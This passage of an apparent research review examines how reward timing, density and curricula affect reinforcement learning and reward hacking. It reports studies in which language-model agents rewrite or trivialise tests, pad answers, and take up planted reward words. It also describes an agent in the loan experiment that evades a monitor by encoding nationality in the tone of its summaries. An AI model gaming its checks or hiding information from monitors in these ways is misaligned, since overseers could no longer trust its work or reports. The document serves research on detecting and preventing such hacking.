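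Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared an outcome reward with process rewards on a task where a program can calculate the true quality of the reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model had to say whether an access policy would allow or block a request, and which features of the request were responsible. One process reward checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. An exact process reward also penalised irrelevant features. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on the exact measure.

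| Reward | Final score on its own measure | Final score on the exact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Exact process reward (two runs) | Same as the exact measure | 0.838 and 0.905 |

With the flawed process reward, the model padded its answers until it cited about eight features, although in one typical example only three mattered. The outcome reward did not cause padding, but the model learned almost nothing from it because it already made the right decision nearly every time. As a result, every attempt in a group earned the same reward in 137 of 150 training steps. The small fall to 0.714 is within the margin of error. In this experiment, the outcome reward was safer than the flawed process reward, but an accurate process reward was better than both.

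### A study that favours dense rewards

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, varied the density, complexity and alignment of rewards across 600 training runs. They report that dense rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones. This contradicts the advice that sparse rewards are safer, but the evidence is weak.

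Shihab and colleagues don't define a dense reward or explain how they identified hacks in these runs. In a separate part of the study, experts labelled 2,156 of 15,247 episodes, and each remaining episode counted as hacking if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. Several of these detectors rely on reward statistics. One flags sudden jumps in the reward, and another flags a weak correlation between the reward and the true objective over 50 steps. A sparse reward stays at zero and then jumps, so it could trigger both even if the agent behaved as intended. If the same detectors labelled the 600 runs, they could have produced part of the reported effect.

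Some of the study's numbers are also inconsistent. Shihab and colleagues list three custom environments but say that the density experiment used five. The 15,247 episodes average about 20 per training run, yet they report that hacking emerged between episodes 200 and 800. They may have analysed only a sample of episodes, but they do not say so. The reported 18.7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much reward density matters.

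### How a hard task favours the hack

In group-relative training, a hack is reinforced most strongly when honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem with an all-or-nothing reward. Fifteen are honest but fail, and one rewrites the tests and scores 1. The hack gets the same large advantage that a single honest success would have received.

Suppose instead that the reward is the share of tests passed, and that five honest attempts pass 20% of the tests, five pass 40% and five pass 60%. The group's average score rises from 0.06 to 0.44, so the hack stands out less. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the all-or-nothing reward on an easier problem, which four of the 15 honest attempts solve.

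| Attempt | Hard problem, all or nothing | Hard problem, partial credit | Easier problem, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hack | +3.87 | +2.62 | +1.48 |
| Best honest attempts | −0.26 | +0.76 | +1.48 |
| Worst honest attempts | −0.26 | −1.11 | −0.67 |

Partial credit reduces the hack's advantage by about a third and gives the best honest attempts a positive advantage, but the hack's is still more than three times as large as any of theirs. On the easier problem, the hack's advantage is no larger than an honest success's, and there are four honest successes to one hack. The loophole is the same in all three cases, so exploration difficulty alone can raise the risk of hacking.

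In the extreme case, honest work cannot succeed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment designed to produce hacking, with 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately wrong. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

### When an honest attempt pays enough

Whether training favours a hack depends on what it pays compared with an honest attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a hack that always pays $b$ and an honest attempt that pays $r$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. In a group of $n$ attempts that includes $k$ hacks, the expected advantage of each hack is

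$$A_{\text{hack}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

if training subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. Whenever $b$ is larger than $pr$, a group that contains both hacks and honest attempts pushes the model towards hacking.

When rewriting the tests earns the same reward as solving the problem, $b$ equals $r$, so the hack is favoured at any success rate below 100%. Partial credit raises the average reward for an honest attempt, but only to 0.4 in the example above, while the hack earns 1. This fits the result from Wong and colleagues, where partial credit seemed to delay hacking slightly but did not prevent it.

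Bottman and Oblomkov study rewards that are higher for a checked answer than for an unchecked one. For example, suppose a model must judge whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" gets a reward of 0.5 without any check, while "buggy" gets 1 if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. If the model can find such an input for 40% of buggy programs, it gets more reward on buggy programs by falsely answering "correct", but at 60% it gets more by looking for the bug.

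The experiments tested small models on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. When honest attempts initially earned more reward on average than the bluff, no run ended with the model almost always bluffing. When honest attempts earned slightly less, the model could sometimes improve fast enough to recover. In four runs on one set of logic puzzles, honest attempts initially earned 5% less than the bluff. The share of honest answers fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four comparison runs, honest answers earned a random reward with the same initial average, so getting better at the puzzles did not increase the reward, and all four runs ended in bluffing.

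### Experiments that change the difficulty

Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of their programming problems while leaving the loophole open. The untrained model solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Without any intervention against hacking, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that all four runs that avoided hacking came from the easy set. Hacking also took hold about 70 steps later on average on the easy set.

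Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether easier problems had only postponed the hacking. The hacking rates hardly changed. Some runs avoided hacking even though rewriting the tests always earned at least as much reward as solving the problem. In those runs, the model may have learned to solve most of the easy problems before it hacked often, and a hack has no advantage over an honest solution when every attempt in a group succeeds.

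Easier problems also differ from hard ones in other ways, such as the length of their solutions. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) therefore directly limited the reward that models could earn honestly. They trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still checked their answers, and their programs failed. After about ten training steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they rewrote the tests again, replacing them with print statements that could not fail.

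Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update. As they lowered the cap from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. Because the problems and the loophole stayed the same, this is good evidence that a shortage of reward for correct solutions drives the return to hacking. Using easier problems kept one model from returning to hacking, but not the other, which still solved fewer problems.

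*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports similar timing in another test environment for reward hacking. Cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. The fall is harder to interpret, because a drop in real performance can be a cause or an effect of hacking.

### A planted hack in a small model

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes the company's own test of a 1-billion-parameter model. The model wrote short texts under rules such as "do not use any commas". Part of its reward came from checks on these rules, and a hidden part came from using the word "silver", which the instructions never mentioned. The table shows how many training steps the hidden reward took to reach 50%.

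| Reward for following the rules | Score for following the rules | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned the hack sooner when it had to pass every check to earn the reward than when the reward was the average of the same checks. Under the stricter reward, almost every text scored zero on the rules, so scores differed mainly by whether a text used the hidden word, "silver". Very easy rules had a similar effect, because every text got full marks. Use of the hidden word spread most slowly when the model could still improve its score by following the rules better.

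Adding a check can make hacking worse. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v". The word "silver" breaks this rule, but many ordinary words do too. This made a high score harder to reach, and the model hacked more. The company compares this with requiring every check to pass.

Even rare hacks can become common during training. In a separate experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using the word "Tuesday". At first, 0.16% of stories contained the word, or about one story every five training steps at 128 stories per step. By step 100, 47.7% contained it. A word that started in 1.56% of stories reached 50% in 18 steps.

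These experiments show how a rewarded behaviour competes with a task, but the model did not have to discover a flaw in a check. Prime Intellect deliberately rewarded the hidden word, and the model could use it while following most of the rules. The company reports no repeat runs of these comparisons, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Its finding about partial credit is in the same direction as that of Wong and colleagues, who saw a smaller effect when the hack replaced the task altogether.

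### Difficulty and hacking after training

Tests of finished models also link difficulty with hacking, although they cannot show which reward caused it. On the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts across the ten easier levels and 458 across the ten harder ones. In Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, five models played three games on a computer that also held the solution and source code with an exploitable bug. Most of the models hacked more on harder versions of the games. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 12 models and found that hacking was rare on tasks with one or two linked steps and rose sharply at five. Longer tasks are harder, but they may also offer more chances to hack.

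More data may also reduce hacking by making honest work easier. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents build machine-learning models for tasks that contain optional shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of the results as hacks. The rate fell as the datasets got larger, perhaps because the real pattern became easier to learn.

However, harder tasks do not always lead to more successful hacking. The models in *Countdown-Code* hacked less on LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier set of programming problems. The researchers suggest that the hacks were also harder to carry out on LeetCode. Harder tasks favour hacking most when the hack itself stays easy, as when a model can rewrite the tests.

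A designer can also make hacking harder without changing how often or how finely the reward is graded. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, changes including better protection for the evaluation and tighter limits on file access cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed about 83% of their tasks.

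## Does it matter when a reward arrives and how far back its credit reaches?

Two agents can receive the same rewards at the same times and still learn different behaviour, because the designer also chooses how far back the credit for each reward reaches. Suppose a coding agent writes its own tests and receives a reward of 1 at the end if its program passes them. In one five-step episode, it writes tests that almost any program would pass, then submits a program that doesn't do what the task requires. The table shows the return from each step.

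| Step | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Write very easy tests | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Read the existing code | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Write a faulty program | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Submit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no discount, training reinforces the easy tests as strongly as the submission, although writing them earned nothing at the time. A discount of 0.9 cuts their credit to 0.73, but it would cut the credit for thorough tests equally. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) objects to discounting in general because actions close to the reward get a stronger signal whether or not they mattered, and the signal for an important early decision can become too weak to use. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an action 100 steps before the reward keeps about 0.003% of it.

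A discount can even favour an exploit that takes fewer steps than a real solution. Suppose the easy tests take five steps, a real solution takes 20, and each earns a reward of 1 at the end. With $\gamma = 1$, both are worth 1 from the first step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the exploit is worth 0.66 and the real solution 0.14.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to prefer short episodes. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a discount to shorten answers to school mathematics problems by 22% for one model and 13% for another, with no significant change in accuracy. In *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. A lower $\gamma$ moved it towards about 5.6 guesses, the number needed if each guess halves the range. *GEM* adds that this incentive does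 not work with GRPO, which gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that starting with a discount and raising $\gamma$ to 1 during training, which might seem to offer the benefits of both, is impractical for language models. Their reward usually comes at the end of the response, where the discount shrinks it most, and the size of the reward would keep changing as $\gamma$ rose.

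### Training each step on its own prospects

With $\gamma = 0$, the easy tests earn no credit, but neither does any useful preparation. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), keeps the short reach of credit and uses judgement to reward useful preparation. It targets multi-step reward hacking, where getting the high return takes at least two steps.

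The method treats each step as follows. The agent acts, and the environment pays any immediate reward. An overseer, which can be a person, a rule or a model, then judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training raises the sum of the two for that action,

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Rewards from later steps do not count at all.

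Suppose the overseer checks only whether tests are correct and gives both easy and thorough tests 0.8. A program then scores 1 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Undiscounted training credits the easy tests with 1.8 and the thorough ones with 1.4, so it favours the exploit. MONA credits both with 0.8, which removes the exploit's advantage even if the overseer doesn't notice it. But the agent then has no reason to write thorough tests unless the overseer scores them higher.

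The same change would stop the farming in the corridor. If each onward door gives a reward of 0.1 and only the next reward counts, the onward door is the better choice in every room, because going back gives no immediate reward and the agent ignores what it could collect afterwards. Gao and colleagues' Delta rule, which discounts process rewards completely, works in a similar way.

### What happened in the experiments

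Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in each comparison. The frequency, grading and source of the rewards therefore stayed fixed, and only how far back their credit reached changed.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers left room for learning by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on good tests the researchers held back. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. Both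 agents tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The plots cover ten runs of each method.

The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information. The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

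The agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, but almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left little disposable income. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its results.

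The monitor's penalty does not seem to have caused the agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The later reward for a correct decision gave the agent the incentive to pass the information on.

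The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original project's released data. The ordinarily trained agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

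MONA rewards every step, yet it removes the incentive for a kind of hack that a single final reward encourages. For example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 only for passing its own tests has an incentive to make them easy. The advice that sparse rewards are safer doesn't account for this kind of hack, because it concerns how many things the agent can exploit, not how many steps it can use to exploit them.

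### What the short reach costs

An agent trained this way learns only plans whose value its overseer can recognize. Suppose the last door of the corridor is locked and the key is in a side room. If the overseer doesn't know about the key, it approves of the doors that lead onward, and the agent never fetches the key. Ordinary training could find the key by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's famous move, which an overseer would have been unlikely to approve because it looked like a mistake to expert players. They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people may be unable to check.

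The designer can choose a compromise. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version in which only the next $M$ steps count. A discount reduces credit gradually and never cuts it off entirely. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made hacking more likely but also helped the agent do the task when the approval was noisy. Even with very noisy approval, at least one horizon length gave good performance without hacking.

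MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. On its second step, the coding agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge well. An agent can also try to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking, since the overseer's approval counts towards its reward.

The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its judgement. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and the result served as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. Its reward depended on a later outcome, even though the agent was trained to optimise only one step ahead.

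This rules out many popular process rewards, including those of Gao and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues, which judge a step by whether a model goes on to reach the right answer. A step that makes a faulty check easier to pass could earn a high score. An overseer who asks whether the step makes sense would avoid this problem but could still be wrong.

Heath tested replacing ideal approval with a learned model in Camera Dropbox. One classifier predicted whether a move belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. The best of these agents did not hack, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, as Heath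 points out, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The hack classifier also needed examples of the hack, which a designer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

### Moving the reward to earlier steps

Another way to change the timing is to give the outcome reward sooner. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to predict an episode's total reward from what had happened so far. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. A correction at the end adds any difference between the actual reward and the final prediction, so each episode's total stays the same.

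In the coding example, suppose the network predicts 0.4 after the agent reads the request, 0.9 after it writes the easy tests, 0.9 after it reads the code and 1 after it writes the program. The rewards for the five steps are then 0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0. The total is still 1, but half of it now arrives when the agent writes the easy tests.

Redistributing rewards within each episode without changing their total leaves every policy's expected return the same when $\gamma = 1$, so the best policy stays the best. With a discount, the best policy may change because a reward's value depends on when it arrives. For example, when $\gamma = 0.9$, moving a reward of 1 from the fifth step to the second raises its value at the start from 0.66 to 0.9. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* also redistributes rewards without changing their total, but it lets the training algorithm apply a discount afterwards, so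 the best policy might not stay the same.

Like potential-based shaping, redistribution preserves the value of exploits. Better credit assignment can help an agent learn the hack faster, because the reward for easy tests now arrives immediately.

In an ideal redistribution, the expected future reward after each step is zero, because each step has already been credited for its contribution. An agent could then learn well from immediate rewards alone, as a MONA agent does. But the redistributed rewards are calculated from outcomes, which MONA does not allow for its approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who played out each episode and calculated approval from the result would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

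Potential-based shaping adds rewards but leaves the original reward at the end of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a task to show why this can be slow. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect the reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 at once and 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening gives 50 at once and nothing later. As the delay grew, the learning time of shaping methods increased exponentially relative to that of the researchers' own method, RUDDER.

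The advantage was smaller on ordinary games. RUDDER's final score was higher than a PPO baseline's in 29 of 52 Atari games and lower in the other 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where how the player steers the ball determines points that come much later.

Prediction errors can also create false rewards at intermediate steps. The network may credit the wrong step if a later observation is enough to predict the reward. For example, if the final screen shows that every test passed, the network can give the earlier steps no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduced this problem by feeding the network the changes between successive states. Splitting credit unevenly is risky when the predictor is poor, and in Zhou and colleagues' retail experiments, spreading credit evenly worked better than concentrating it on a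 few turns.

Researchers have since adapted reward redistribution to language models. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), lists two such methods, RED and SPA-RL, and *RREDCoT* (2026) redistributes the final reward over segments of a model's reasoning. *RREDCoT* notes that estimating each segment's value by sampling continuations would be too slow for regular training, unless the segments were much longer and the credit coarser. As with progress rewards, redistribution makes no difference to basic group-relative training, which uses only each attempt's total reward.

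### Sparse first or dense first

Designers can also change the reward during training. Zhao and colleagues faded out the process reward for their video-editing agent and finished training on the outcome reward alone. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, recommend the opposite order, with the sparse reward first. The agent receives their sparse reward only when it comes close enough to a goal. Their dense reward adds potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the agent approaches the goal.

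The experiments compared four schedules on simulated control tasks and mazes. The two mixed schedules switched after roughly a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training, and the table gives each one's best score across those three switching times.

| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
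| Moving a pole on a cart to a target | 0.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Finding a goal in a cluttered playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

Starting with the sparse reward gave the best result on every task, but choosing the best of three switching times inflates the scores of both mixed schedules. The switching time mattered a lot. On the robot arm task, switching at either of the two earlier times scored about 66, hardly better than using the dense reward alone. On the landing task, switching at the middle time averaged only 63, with very large differences between runs.

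Park and colleagues suggest that early sparse rewards encourage the agent to explore widely, and that a later dense reward helps it refine what it has learned. In the playroom, agents with a dense reward from the start took more direct routes and saw less of the room. They compare this with Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that first wandered through a maze without food later did better than rats that had found food there from the beginning.

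The zeros for the robot arm are weaker evidence against starting with a dense reward than they appear, because the dense phase lasted at most a quarter of training. An agent that could not yet reach the target by then would have been left with the sparse reward, from which agents learned nothing when they trained on it alone. A later switch might have helped, but Park and colleagues did not try one.

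The two orders also address different problems. In Park and colleagues' tasks, the dense reward is designed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to remove it at the end. They worry instead that it narrows exploration at the start. The video-editing agent's process reward caused harm later in training. A designer who doubts that the dense reward favours the right behaviour has good reason to finish training on the outcome reward, provided the agent can succeed by then.

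Starting with sparse rewards also requires an agent that can learn from exploring without reward. The robot arm agents did better after a sparse phase even though they learned nothing useful from the sparse reward alone, so the benefit probably came from the experience they gathered. In group-relative training, a sparse phase would barely change a language model's performance on tasks it cannot yet solve.

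*RSPO* doesn't have to choose an order for the two rewards because it uses them for different purposes. Dense rewards guide some of the exploration, so the agent reaches situations it would rarely find with the outcome reward alone. The final policy also learns from those attempts, but the outcome reward determines what it learns to do.

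## Can exploration be made easier without paying for intermediate steps?

A designer can keep a sparse reward and still make it easier to find. In the corridor, the designer could set a nearer room as the target at first, start the agent closer to the goal or with some skill already, or have it look for rooms it has not seen. None of these methods rewards the agent for each door toward the goal, but each gives the agent something else to exploit.

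### Counting a failure as a success at something else

An agent that is sent to room 10 but only gets to room 5 has failed, but it has found out how to reach room 5. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) builds a training method on this idea. The agent receives a target as well as its current state. The method stores each attempt twice, once with the original target and once with a target that the attempt did reach, and recalculates the reward for the second copy. Opening a door has the same effect whatever the target is, so the second copy is a real success. A neural network that has learned to choose onward doors when the target is room 3, 4 or 5 may then also choose them when it is room 10.

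The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" uses a row of switches. Each move flips one switch, and the agent loses a point per move until the row matches a random target pattern, so all failed episodes score the same. DQN alone solved the task with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible settings. With hindsight replay, it solved the task with 50 switches, which have about a quadrillion.

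Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and hold it at a target. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks from the sparse reward, but with hindsight replay it solved all three almost perfectly. The best version used positions that the object reached later in the same episode as the new goals for each move.

They then replaced the sparse reward with shaped ones based on the object's distance from the target. The arm failed at every task, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push could move the box the wrong way and reduce its reward. This is evidence against simple distance rewards but not against all shaping, because the arm no longer received the original reward for success, which potential-based shaping would have kept. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning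 conference, suggested adding a task on which shaping alone was known to work. Popov and colleagues' Lego robot had succeeded at such a task with a much more elaborate reward.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) calls hindsight replay the most common form of relabelling and says it assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a known function gives the goal each state achieves. The second assumption is easy to meet when the goal is a box's position, but no simple function turns a video of a robot into the instruction the robot carried out.

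*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model for this step. When fewer than 80% of a group's rollouts succeed, the model is shown one failure and writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". It then checks every rollout in the group against that instruction, and the robot trains on both the new instruction and the original one. On a real robot that had never put the green container in the bowl, this raised success to 56% within 160 rollouts, compared with 22% for ordinary GRPO.

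In simulation, relabelling also worked better than a learned reward for progress towards the original instruction. With relabelling, 70% to 80% of groups were usable, compared with 20% to 40% with either the sparse or the progress reward. Xu and colleagues conclude that denser feedback is not enough when the robot rarely makes progress on the task it was given. However, their training code discards groups with a low average reward even when the rewards within them differ, which may have disadvantaged the progress reward.

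The robot has no direct incentive to fail on purpose, because it earns the extra reward for moving the tape only when instructed to move the tape. In one test, a robot told to close a microwave reached for a mug instead, but it stopped doing so as this training raised its success from 0% to 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups, success fell back to 0%, so the instructions must match the behaviour.

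This approach is vulnerable to mistakes by the labelling model. If the model labels hovering over a mug as picking it up, the agent is rewarded for hovering. Xu and colleagues allowed the model two other outputs, one for when nothing happened and one for unclear cases, and removing either reduced the gains. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels failed attempts by language agents, keeps a new goal only if the record of the attempt supports the goal's factual claims and two judge models rate the attempt as a success.

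### Choosing an easier task

Relabelling creates easier tasks from the agent's own failures, but a designer can also supply easier tasks directly. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never succeeded at first. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, from the centre to the end of one of ten branches, each ten nodes long. The reward was 1 for the right path and 0 otherwise.

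Ordinary group-relative training failed, as expected, and so did two methods that give credit for individual steps and one that encourages varied attempts. One of the step methods was the progress reward from Setlur and colleagues. Prakash and Buvanesh used it with provers that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs, so about half or more of the steps received a signal. The model still solved nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers solved the graphs too differently from the model being trained.

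Adding easier graphs to the training set worked without changing the reward or the algorithm, but only if the added graphs were the right kind.

| Easier graphs in the training set | Learned the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Two branches of five nodes | No |
| Five branches of two nodes | No |
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes |

An easy task can reward a shortcut that fails on a harder one. When the easy task had two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When its branches had two nodes each, the model looked up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. Each habit earned full reward on the easy half of the training set, so the average reward stopped rising at about 0.5. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, since a designer may not know in advance which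 one will lead the model to learn the right method.

Mathematics problems gave the opposite result. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. The model solved these problems in 0.57% of later attempts, and training on 256 of them raised the success rate to 13.6%. When 256 easier problems were added to the training set, the rate reached only 8.2%, and with about 1,000 added, it reached only 2.2%.

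Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference. Problems the model can already solve produce most of the training signal, and the resulting updates can slow progress on the others. The hard problems also made up only about a fifth of the largest mixture, which may explain part of the drop. In a smaller test that paired one hard problem with one easy one, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a closely related one. This could explain the different result on the graphs, since one search method solves all of them, while two mathematics problems may have little in common.

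The order of the tasks matters too. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles about two or three people, then on puzzles about four or five. The model's average accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 41.2% when the same puzzles came in random order and 31.0% before training.

Practitioners use staged training for the same reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the reward stayed at zero for 156 training steps, until the team switched to an easier starting task. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) starts with three sets of tasks on which the model succeeds about 2% of the time. A set of longer tasks, with a success rate of 0.4%, is added only after skills from the first stage have raised that rate. Easier problems can also reduce hacking, as they did in Wong and colleagues' programming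 experiments.

### Starting closer to the goal

Suppose the corridor agent starts in room 9 and the designer ends each attempt at the first wrong door. The agent chooses correctly half the time, so it needs two attempts on average to find the right door. Once it knows that door, it can start in room 8, where it again has one door to learn. Learning all ten doors this way takes about 20 attempts on average. Under the same rule, an agent that always starts in room 0 and guesses succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

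The designer must be able to put the agent in those states. Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded one state in which the robot arm already held the box and started half of the pick-and-place episodes from it. At first they could not train the arm without this, but they later found that placing some targets on the table worked instead.

For language models, Qu and colleagues provide the opening of a written solution and tell the model to continue from there. They use the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. Half of the training problems include this help. The model trains only on text it writes itself, and it is rewarded only for a correct final answer. The table shows how often the trained models solved the hard problems.

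| Training problems | Without openings | With openings |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easier | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 14.0% |

The openings helped most when the training set also contained easier problems. These figures are for the training problems, but accuracy also rose on new problems. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 37.8% after training on hard problems with openings and 31.0% after training on hard problems without them.

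An agent can exploit an easy start by learning only the end of the task. If the corridor agent always starts in room 9, it earns full reward for one door and never has to learn the other nine. Qu and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the opening. The model solved more problems with openings but fewer without them. They think a model that goes back over the opening also learns to reach that point by itself. *CanvasAnneal* (2026) gives partly completed answers to a different type of language model, and found that training only from assisted starts was generally not enough.

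### Learning from demonstrations first

Imitating worked examples first can also raise a model's starting success rate. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) trained a model to reason in Japanese. Without imitation, on average, 58% of the measured reward groups had no differences in reward, so they provided no signal for group-relative training. With imitation first, the share stayed below 7%.

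Imitation can also damage a model that already reasons well. When Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to copy full human solutions, its success rate on the hard problems rose only from 0.6% to 2.0%, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are usually much shorter than the model's own reasoning and rarely include the false starts and corrections it relies on. Reinforcement learning after imitation gave almost no gain over reinforcement learning alone.

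Demonstrations can teach exploits as well as skills. If some example programs pass their tests by printing the expected outputs, the model starts training with a hack it might otherwise take a long time to find. In Prime Intellect's test with planted words, the word that was more common at the start took over much sooner.

### Paying for novelty

A corridor agent that prefers unseen rooms reaches the goal within 65 moves without any reward for progress. Designers often create this preference with a bonus. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual form as

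$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the task's own reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the bonus, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their weights. The bonus depends on what the agent has already experienced, so the same room can pay well today and almost nothing later. A simple version is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state. The first visit pays 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01.

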